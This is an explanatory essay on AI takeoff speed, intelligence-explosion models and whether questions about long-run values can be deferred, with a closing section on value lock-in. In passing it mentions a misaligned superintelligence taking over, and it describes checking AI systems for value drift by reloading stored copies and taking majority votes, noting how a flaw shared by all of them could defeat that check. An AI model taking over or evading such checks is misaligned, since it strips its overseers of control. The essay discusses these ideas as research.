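# AI takeoff speed and whether questions about long-run values can wait

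## The argument for leaving long-run value questions until later

Long-run value questions are questions about what the far future should contain, such as who counts morally, how many beings should exist and who should own what. AI safety researchers discuss them because a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) could carry out plans that shape the world for a very long time, and those plans would need a goal. Some researchers think people must settle on that goal before they build such a system. Others think it is enough for now to build AI that follows limited instructions and accepts correction, to avoid doing anything irreversible, and to return to the large questions later with the AI's help.

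The idea of waiting came fairly late to the debate. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai recalls at first seeing only three ways for AI to go well despite the difficulty of philosophy. People could solve the important philosophical problems and program in the answers, work out how philosophical reasoning works and program that in, or have the AI learn philosophy from humans. Each of these puts a good deal of philosophy into the AI. Other people then suggested two routes that would let people build the AI first and find the answers afterwards, which made Dai slightly more optimistic. Humanity might halt technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and spend thousands or even millions of years thinking (a "long reflection"). Or AI systems might stay correctable by their users and keep those users safe until the ones who care about philosophy have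 worked it out. Dai still expects something to go wrong along the way.

### Population ethics, digital minds and space

Population ethics compares futures that contain different numbers of people. Suppose one future holds a billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another holds 200 billion people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. (The units are arbitrary.) Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, so the first future scores 100 billion and the second 200 billion, and the second wins. Critical-level theories hold that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold *c*. They subtract the threshold from each life before adding:

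V = Σ (wᵢ − c)

If *c* is 5, the first future scores 95 billion and the second scores minus 800 billion, which makes the second future, the one totalism ranks highest, far worse than an empty universe.

When there is a whole cosmos to fill, a disagreement like this puts a great deal of value at stake. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests that a critical-level theorist's ideal world might have around 1% of the value a totalist thinks possible, if the most efficient way to produce welfare is to create huge numbers of modestly happy lives. A critical-level theorist might find the totalist's ideal world actively bad. Philosophers who specialize in the question have not agreed on an answer.

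The moral status of digital minds is a different kind of problem because people also lack some of the facts. Nobody knows what would make a non-biological system conscious, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that companies will build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing or agreeing whether the systems can feel anything. Even a finished science of consciousness would leave hard ethical questions, such as what counts as death for a being that can branch into several copies and be restored from stored data, and whether a thousand near-identical copies should count a thousand times. If each copy had a vote, power would go to whichever beings copied themselves fastest. According to the paper, companies also have commercial reasons to build companions that act as if they had feelings and to train other systems to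 deny having any.

One developer, Anthropic, already treats the matter as open. It publishes a constitution for its Claude models, a written statement of how the AI should behave. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expects the document to change over time, including what it says about possible AI consciousness. Anthropic also has a team that studies whether advanced AI systems could be conscious.

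The third case is the division of resources in space. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country or company that moved industry off the planet first could come to dwarf everyone else without using force. Further out, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that there are about 10 billion reachable galaxies with around 100 billion stars each. The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. Star systems also look easier to defend than to attack, so the first settlers might keep whatever they reach. Shares could go to whoever arrives first, to countries, to individual people, or partly to beings who do not exist yet. The right choice depends on population ethics and on the status of digital minds, so the three cases are connected.

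### Narrow and ambitious value learning

If an AI had to understand all of this before anyone could use it safely, waiting would be impossible. The argument that it doesn't have to goes back to a distinction Paul Christiano drew in 2015. Christiano, an alignment researcher, later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he imagines building an AI that learns what he wants and helps him get it, and observes that people understand this goal in very different ways.

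On the ambitious reading, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If the person died, the AI could go on pursuing their goals. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. Over months and years, it might do things the person would never have chosen, because it judges that they serve what the person really wants.

On the narrow reading, the AI learns the smaller goals that someone is pursuing at the moment, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new ones. It may correct an error that the user would recognise as an error, but it does not cancel the appointment based on its own theory of the good life.

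The argument for waiting requires narrow alignment to combine this modest sort of help with correctability (also called corrigibility), meaning that people can still change the system's goals later. In his interview with Filan, Christiano later used the term "intent alignment" for an AI that tries to do what its user wants, which leaves open how far into the future those wants extend.

The word "narrow" has a second use that can mislead. *What is narrow value learning?* applies it to any method that produces good behaviour in a limited domain, including plain imitation of a human. In this sense, a program that figures out what food someone likes is very narrow, and one that helps someone achieve their life goals is not narrow at all. The argument about waiting depends on Christiano's sense. A system could handle every sort of office task, which is a wide domain, and still be narrow in his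 sense because it leaves its user's long-run values alone.

Christiano finds the ambitious approach attractive in theory but very hard to carry out. It requires understanding human preferences exactly where people are uncertain and inconsistent, such as on how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that there is always a unified fact about what someone wants. It also requires extrapolating to unfamiliar questions, such as population ethics and which creatures to care about. He does not see how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

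He then gives three reasons to think the narrow approach goes further than it first appears.

His first reason is that an AI could learn humans' instrumental goals, the things they want for the sake of other things, and pursue them with all its ingenuity. Many of these goals are clear, such as staying in effective control of AI systems, acquiring resources, and better understanding the world and what humans themselves want. The AI would not necessarily lose out to less scrupulous competitors, and whatever it acquired would remain under human control. It would need a robust grasp of a concept like "meaningful control", which is a substantial requirement, but it would not need to resolve cases where human intuitions conflict. It could also keep gathering data and asking its users questions as circumstances changed.

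Christiano's next reason, which he calls "process", is that an AI might infer enough to help a person think well about what they want for distant galaxies, even if nobody can infer what that is. The mistakes people make when they deliberate presumably run counter to what they are trying to do at the time, so an assistant that understands only their short-term aims could still help remove them. The person could also be given plenty of time, a large community of advisers and automated tools. This process might even define value, so that an outcome is valuable to the extent that the person would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation.

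The last reason is bootstrapping. If people with capable AI assistants can form and execute very sophisticated plans, help with short-term goals may be all they need, since each round of help puts them in a better position to decide what to do next.

In the same essay, however, Christiano says it is unclear whether anything short of the maximally ambitious approach can solve the problem people ultimately care about. He argues that a sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than humans can, and that people will eventually want to use those plans, which go far beyond correcting errors that a human can easily spot. He expects effective narrow value learning to make superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, but adds that researchers do not understand the relationship between the two very well.

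### What deferral can mean

People who say that value questions can wait may have any of three things in mind.

People who want to leave long-run value questions until later may want to postpone a decision, which means leaving the question open and acting so that it stays open. Forethought uses the word "viatopia" for the intended result, a society that has not reached its final form but is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Similarly, a teenager with little idea of what to do in life can still know that a good education keeps options open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying events that could force civilisation onto a single trajectory. A temporary international ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System would postpone a decision in this sense.

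They may instead want to postpone research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about medicine. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, extra funding for manual searches today has limited upside, because the later work will far exceed it. Someone who thinks philosophy is like drug discovery in this respect will tell philosophers to work on something else for now.

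People may instead want to delegate the question to somebody or something else. Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values by reflecting on moral arguments. This would happen once people have strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, coherent, good at philosophy and well tested on smaller decisions. If there are no moral facts for them to discover, the AIs could decide as a parliament would, weighing each moral view by the share of humanity that would hold it after ideal reflection. For example, the weights might be 50% for totalism, 30% for a person-affecting view (roughly, that morality concerns making people better off and gives little or no weight to creating more of them) and 20% for a critical-level theory. Christiano's "process" is a milder form of delegation, to a procedure that the person still takes part in.

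Postponing an action, postponing research on values, and delegating moral choices to AI are different things, and it is possible to do one without the others. A government could sign a ban on interstellar probes and fund research on population ethics in the same week. A company could delegate moral choices to its model tomorrow without postponing anything.

### The argument in five premises

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a short version of the argument in order to dispute it. In this version, superintelligence will either be badly misaligned, in which case it takes over and other problems no longer matter, or be aligned, in which case people can use it to solve them, so alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

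This moves quickly over several assumptions. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and with that term in hand the argument looks like this:

1. People can build and direct powerful AI without settling long-run values.
2. Nothing that anyone does before or during takeoff will fix those values irreversibly.
3. AI help will let people answer the questions better later than they can now.
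4. Those in power will use that help and act on the results.
5. Work done now would add little to what people and AI systems do then.

Premise 1 applies Christiano's narrow approach to very capable systems. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage in which Anthropic hopes for something similar, that Claude may not need to resolve the hard philosophical questions before trying to be ethical, just as human beings do not.

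Premise 2 is about both the world and AI. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly says that humanity can get some things about the transition wrong as long as it avoids "irrecoverable mistakes". As for the AI itself, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* distinguishes an aligned superintelligence with locked-in values from one that does what its masters say and lets them change its goals. If the values are locked in, people must do the moral philosophy beforehand, so the argument for waiting requires an AI whose goals can be changed later.

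Premise 3 rests on the hope that careful thought with superintelligent help would uncover good decisions that are not obvious and prevent grave moral errors. *For A Deep Reflection* makes this case and adds that it holds even if there are no objective moral truths, since careful thinking can still improve decisions. Premise 4 concerns the people who would receive the advice. One commenter on Dai's post was most optimistic about correctable AI, assuming that enough of its overseers would care about getting the philosophy right. Delegating the decision to AI changes this premise, but the premise is still needed because somebody in power has to hand the decision over.

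Someone who accepts premises 1 to 4 has a reason to put off the decision. They also need premise 5 to have a reason to put off the research.

Takeoff speed, meaning how much calendar time takeoff lasts, matters to each premise for a different reason. It matters to premise 1 because it affects how long developers have to notice that a system has misunderstood its instructions, and how often the system can check with its users before its abilities change again. It matters to premise 2 because it affects how large a lead one group can gain over the others, and how many years treaties, precedents and property claims have to become hard to change. Premise 3 depends on how much time passes between AI becoming useful on value questions and the answers becoming hard to change. Speed matters to premise 4 because people do not speed up along with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*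 illustrates this by imagining the technological change of the past century in a world where everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Speed could affect premise 5 in either direction. A rapid surge of AI labour might make today's research look trivial, or it might leave decision-makers so little time that they have to rely on research people had already finished.

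## What takeoff speed means and how fast AI is advancing

All five premises depend on how long takeoff lasts, and researchers have never agreed on how to measure that. Some use calendar time, some track the world economy, and others prefer to count how much useful work people get done before superintelligence arrives. The same takeoff can be fast by one measure and slow by another.

### Calendar time, world output and useful work

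The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which measures takeoff speed by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' summary, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Usage has since changed. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes the classic "fast takeoff" view as one in which AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

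Neither end of Bostrom's interval is a precise point in time. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so they may not reach human level on any particular day. Cotra points out that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) within a year or two often have a fairly mild version of it in mind. They therefore date the start of takeoff earlier, which makes their predicted takeoff look longer than it would under a more demanding definition.

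In 2018, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This test doesn't require anyone to recognise human-level AI. At steady growth of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an enormous economic upheaval.

A slow takeoff could also feel sudden, as an example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, and people produce 100 units a year while AI produces slightly more than 1. If AI output triples every year, total output in successive years is about 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. If human output grows by even 1% a year, total output doubles over the first four years, so this passes the test for a slow takeoff. But annual growth rises from about 2% to 100%, and three years before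 total output reaches 400, it is only 11% above what people produce alone.

Economic output can also fail to reflect important advances in AI. A company could gain great power from an AI it has built before selling it to anyone, with little change in output. Firms that adopt a new technology may even produce less for a while as they reorganise around it.

*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post from a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, proposes measuring takeoff instead by the amount of useful work on AI alignment that humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. Suppose the first human-level AIs are fast-running simulations of people who share humanity's values. Superintelligence might arrive a few days later, but humanity, including the simulated people, could have done years of thinking by then. A less exotic possibility is that better tools make every computer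 scientist a hundred times as productive.

One reader objected that nobody knows how much work alignment requires, and that people's productivity changes a lot in a crisis, as it did in the Second World War. Without knowing how much work is needed or how fast people will do it, nobody can use the measure to tell whether a given takeoff is slow enough. The objection seems right about forecasting. But someone who wants to postpone value questions cares about how much good thinking gets done before the answers become hard to change, which the proposal takes into account and calendar time leaves out.

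### Continuous growth can be fast

In a continuous takeoff, AI passes through many intermediate levels of ability, which it skips in a discontinuous one. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example of a discontinuous takeoff in which a single key insight turns AI from a brute-force pattern matcher into something with true intelligence, taking it directly from far below human level to human level or beyond.

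People often call continuous takeoff "slow" and discontinuous takeoff "fast", which is confusing because continuity doesn't determine speed. If an AI became 10% more capable every week on some suitable scale, weekly tests would show a smooth curve, but after six months it would be about twelve times as capable as when it started. A takeoff could also be discontinuous but slow. One insight might take AI from well below human level to human level overnight, after which researchers might need thirty years to get any further.

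Christiano expects continuity mainly because a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a better one. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AI first, and it will already have a large effect on the world. The best-known counterexample is evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but only groups of humans can do science. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting for scientific ability, so nothing pushed chimpanzees to get better at it, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness. He doesn't regard this as conclusive, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

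Continuity matters to the argument about waiting because it affects whether people will see weaker versions of a problem before the serious one. It doesn't determine how long they will have to respond.

### How AI research could feed back on itself

The usual reason for expecting a short takeoff is that AI systems may take over the work of improving AI. Bostrom put the general idea in an equation, which appears in *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the subject:

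Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While humans do the research, optimization power grows slowly. Once the AI does it, every improvement also increases the effort available for the next one. Recalcitrance may rise at the same time, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Progress speeds up if optimization power grows faster than recalcitrance. When this happens because AI systems are doing AI research, it is called an intelligence explosion.

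Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine a version of this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do all the research that human staff now do at AI companies and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Progress can then come only from software, which they define broadly to include model design, training methods, data and the programs built around the model. If progress still accelerates under these conditions, they call the result a software intelligence explosion. It would need only ordinary improvements that feed into the next round of research, not new factories or a jump in ability.

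A model from growth economics makes the idea precise. Let S be the level of software, which one can think of as the amount of useful work that a given set of chips can do. Let L be research labour. Then

dS/dt = k · L^λ · S^(1−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way, so that twice as many people don't make twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

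Now let the AI do the research. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L is proportional to S. Putting S in place of L and dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate:

(dS/dt) / S ∝ S^(λ−β) = S^(β(r−1)), where r = λ/β

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is greater than 1, growth speeds up as software improves. If r equals 1, software grows at a constant percentage rate. If r is less than 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

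Take ten doublings, which multiply S about a thousandfold, and suppose the first takes six months.

| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long | about a week | about 19 months |
| Equally long | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 times as long | about 31 months | about 156 months |

A β of 0.5 with an r of 2 gives roughly the top row, and a β of 1.25 with an r of 0.8 gives roughly the bottom one. Nobody can observe these two numbers directly, yet plausible-looking changes in them lengthen the takeoff from a year and a half to thirteen years.

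### What the evidence says about r

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If software doubled every six months while cumulative effort took nine months to double, for instance, r would be 1.5. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Their evidence on software comes from several kinds of AI. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the research organisation Epoch estimated a halving time of about 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14). An informal analysis found that the cost of running language models halved every 3.6 months, although part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson choose a middle estimate, with efficiency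 doubling about every six months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which means r is above 1. If so, the first systems to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

The six-month starting point in the table is close to Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace under human researchers. They expect that soon after full automation, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If so, even the first doubling would take less than six months.

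The estimate of r is much less certain than the arithmetic based on it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, since existing studies rely on flawed data and models. AI also improves by gaining new abilities. Eth and Davidson suspect these have mattered more than doing old tasks more efficiently, but they have no good way to measure them.

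The most serious problem concerns computing power. While AI software was improving, companies were also buying far more chips, so researchers could run more and larger experiments. Some software improvements also work better in larger training runs. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips stays nearly fixed, so these benefits disappear. Davidson says in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that if algorithmic progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, the estimate of r should be halved too. An r of 1.5 would become 0.75, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Davidson thinks this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion, though he considers one a serious possibility.

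Even if software alone was not enough, hardware improvements could still help cause an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes the software feedback loop from two hardware loops, one in which AI might design better chip technology and another in which it might automate chip production. But building a chip factory takes far longer than training a model, so an explosion that depended on new factories would give people more time.

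### Whether a shortage of data would slow it down

Current AI systems need far more examples than a person does to learn a skill, and sceptics argue that automated researchers will run out of useful examples. People need practice to get good at most jobs, and AI companies don't have records of that practice, often because none exist. Simulated practice might not help much either if the AI can't tell whether it has done well at a task it doesn't yet understand.

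Davidson accepts that data will slow an intelligence explosion but doubts it will prevent one. He describes two problems that would arise once AI was doing the research.

AI learns today's methods from an enormous amount of human writing. It learned about the Transformer, the design behind current language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code, and would have learned far less from the original paper alone. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written tutorials about it. The AI would have to produce similarly varied examples for its successors or find ways to learn from fewer. Davidson calls this extra work a "paradigm tax".

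The other problem is the quality of training data. Companies now improve it by filtering out bad text, paying experts to demonstrate their work, and building exercises out of software that people have written. These methods all draw on human skill, so they can't supply examples above the level of the best humans. AI would have to make those from scratch, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one.

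Davidson thinks both problems make every stage harder by roughly the same amount, which would lengthen the process without stopping its acceleration. In the top row of the table, if every doubling took 50% longer, the total would rise from about 19 months to about 29, but each doubling would still take 0.7 times as long as the previous one. He would be surprised if data made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, or about 39 months in this example.

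This estimate depends heavily on the handicap being "roughly the same amount" at each stage. If it instead grew by half each time, because every new method took the AI further from anything humans had written about, each doubling would take 1.05 times as long as the last (0.7 × 1.5). Progress would no longer accelerate, and the ten doublings would take more than six years even with the first one unchanged. Davidson expects a constant handicap because each new paradigm will arrive without a human literature, just as the one before it did. This is reasonable but hasn't been tested, since no AI has yet had to master a research field that humans didn't create.

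The dispute is often about sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of data. AI will probably need new paradigms to become more sample-efficient, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, but optimists such as Davidson expect a quick solution because human learning proves that one exists. Davidson adds that learning methods transfer better than trained systems do. A neural network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero learning method mastered both games. This supports his argument that automated researchers could find a general learning method inside a data centre, though the method would still need examples of each job to learn it.

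### Why generation time limits runaway growth

In the top row of the table, the first ten doublings take about 19 months, and all later doublings combined take less than one more month. Mathematically, S reaches infinity at 20 months. Nobody expects that to happen, so the pattern must break before then.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord objects that the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real feedback comes in steps, because people or AI systems have to design, train and deploy a model before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. (He also uses the letter r, but for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β in the notation above. Both versions have their threshold at 1, but his values can't otherwise be compared with Eth and Davidson's.)

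If the generation time has any lower limit above zero, only finitely many generations fit into a finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity by any particular date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. It could do so only if the generation times shrank so quickly that their sum was finite. Ord illustrates this with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double computing speed. The doubling lets them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

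Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. A program that helps a model use its tools can be rewritten in seconds, but without changes to the model, repeated rewrites would probably soon stop helping. Eth and Davidson also consider training time a major obstacle, although they think better algorithms could make training runs progressively shorter.

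Ord therefore thinks AI progress could plausibly go through several phases. First, AI improves at a steady percentage rate while humans do the research. As AI takes over the research, the time between generations gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. When that time can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much higher steady percentage rate. Eventually progress levels off as the available improvements run out, which could happen well below the limits of intelligence.

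But such a limit might not help much for people worried about time. If each generation in the top row doubles S once and none can take less than a month, the first six doublings go ahead as before, the remaining four take a month each, and the total is about 21.6 months instead of 19.4. The limit removes the infinity but delays the thousandfold increase by only about two months. Ord says explicitly that his result doesn't make the process safe. Even if automation only made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would still arrive every year.

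Ord also concludes that an explosion would be hard to recognise in its early stages. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That is faster than exponential growth, but it doesn't show that the curve is heading for infinity, because that depends on how the process behaves later. He suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times. These would be easier to interpret than a growth curve, since they bear directly on how far the loop can speed up.

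### What current measurements show

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.) The same study put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a longer doubling time of roughly four months.

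The measure is now close to its upper limit. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon can therefore show that AI improved very quickly up to early 2026, but not whether progress has sped up since.

Ord raises a further problem, which better tasks wouldn't fix. The time horizon behaves like an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. If a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, its horizon would be infinite, yet it might still be worse than a person at learning from few examples or having original ideas. Whether progress curves upwards or follows a straight line can also depend on which reasonable scale is used. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo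 rating scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially.

Evidence about the feedback loop comes mostly from AI companies. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and humans still supervise the work.

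AI can do a large share of research work without making research much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming for simplicity that shares of work equal shares of time. The last human steps can hold up everything else, so research might speed up only modestly until automation is nearly complete, and then speed up a great deal. Davidson prefers to date the start of a software intelligence explosion from the moment when a company could make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He guesses that using both might then make research about ten times as fast as using humans alone.

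Forecasters disagree widely about takeoff speed. Cotra describes the takeoff model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as one in which AI's cognitive abilities grow rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. Other people also expect AGI soon but don't think it will change much, and Cotra suspects that they now account for most of the disagreement about AI risk. A decade ago, sceptics could say that AGI was a century away, but many of them now expect it within ten years, followed by a very long delay before it transforms the world.

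### Progress in AI and change in the world

This delay is separate from the speed of AI research. Cotra proposes measuring it by asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

On what she calls the classic fast view, AI first improves enormously inside data centres over a few months, while physical technology stays much the same. It then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI has to automate the physical side of its own production before it can improve very quickly, so people see factories and machines change along the way. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. The sceptics expect no takeoff. They think automated science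 will make research modestly faster, or only keep it from slowing down.

Davidson's forecast for ordinary work is closer to the fast view. He guesses that within a year of a software intelligence explosion, AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries. If a thousand people in a given job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. He recognises that firms may refuse to hand over their data, since a competitor could use the resulting AI, and that staff may resist being replaced. He answers that an AI company could afford to pay a great deal for the data, or could train a separate system for each firm. Once one firm in a competitive industry had adopted the AI, the others would find it hard not to adopt it too. That argument is weaker for hospitals, courts and government departments, which don't lose customers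 to a faster rival in the same way.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They start by comparing growth in human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies can run grows about 25-fold, because running them becomes around ten times cheaper and the available computing power increases about 2.5 times. Suppose AI and humans each contribute one unit of research effort. A year later, the total would have grown from two units to about 26, whereas human growth alone would have added about 0.05 units.

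This argument holds even without a software intelligence explosion, as long as existing trends continue until AI matches human researchers and for some time afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to slow somewhat. They estimate that it could grow another ten-million-fold in ten years, or about fivefold a year, compared with tenfold or more a year in the recent past. They also expect technology to advance more slowly than research labour grows. Mathematics and computer science could speed up greatly because researchers can do most of the work by reasoning and simulation. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less because they depend on slow or expensive experiments.

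To illustrate this pace, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In that timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

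The speed of AI research determines how much time there is to catch a system's mistakes, and premise 1 of the argument for waiting depends on having that time. The speed of industrial change determines how soon anyone could act on the system's goals at a large scale, for example by building factories in space. If software advances quickly and industry lags, people might have to decide what goals an AI should have years before the first probe leaves the Solar System, while the world outside the AI companies still looks fairly ordinary.

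## How a choice of values could become permanent

According to premise 2, nothing people do before or during takeoff will irreversibly fix humanity's long-run values. History seems to support this. Conquerors, churches and revolutionary parties have often tried to settle permanently how people should live, and later generations have undone most of their work. People who doubt the premise argue that those attempts failed for reasons that advanced AI could remove. Some also describe slower processes that would narrow the range of possible futures without anyone intending it.

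### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a real chance. Suppose nobody can tell today whether the distant future will be democratic. If a war in 2040 makes it nearly certain that it won't be, the outcome locks in that year, even if the last election takes place a century later.

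Global value lock-in applies the same idea to the values of powerful actors. Before it happens, these actors might end up with a wide range of values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor in that civilisation will ever adopt values outside that set.

*What is lock in* reports a simpler definition that Finnveden later gave in an interview: a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill sees a difficulty with such definitions, because a strict reading of "hold" excludes a society that swings between boom and bust for ever, while a loose reading includes almost anything.

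MacAskill thinks the 2022 definition is the best available, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave. In the cases that worry him most, the people in charge could change society at any time but never do. He therefore asks whether an event could easily have gone differently, whether its effects will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and whether they change how good we should expect the future to be.

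On MacAskill's account, premise 2 can fail even if a government keeps every decision formally open to revision. A decision would still be irreversible in practice if the only people able to revise it would never want to.

### An AI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill's clearest example begins after AGI arrives, with a single dominant power that wants some constitution to last indefinitely. That power could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government.

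The dominant power would first train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal. It would then give the AI the means to enforce it. The AI might run the country, or the dominant power might build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building disloyal robots, and to consult the AI in unclear cases. It would also store copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. Finally, as the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original AI from storage to check that their goals had not changed. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

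Storing a mind that holds the chosen values could prevent some of the ways in which human institutions decay. A written constitution is short and vague, so later judges can read new meanings into it, but a stored mind could give an opinion on cases its makers never imagined. Digital error correction could keep the stored copy exact for millions or even billions of years.

Storing a perfect copy doesn't stop the working systems' values from drifting. Learning seems able to change human values, and it might change an AGI's too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could reset systems often, or start several fresh copies of the original for an important decision, brief each one differently and let them argue. It could also take a majority vote. If each of eleven systems had a 10% chance of having drifted, and they drifted independently, a majority would have drifted only about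 3 times in 10,000.

That calculation fails if all the AIs share the same flaw, a problem Wei Dai raised in reply to the proposal. For example, an AI in a civilisation that has locked in the goal of maximising pleasure might find a convincing but wrong argument that a new design produces twice as much pleasure from the same resources. If the argument exploits a weakness in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, they would vote for it. The institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, even if this ended philosophy, but Dai doubts that anyone could design a filter that reliably catches such arguments. Finnveden broadly agreed that the reliability of such reasoning is an open question for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values.

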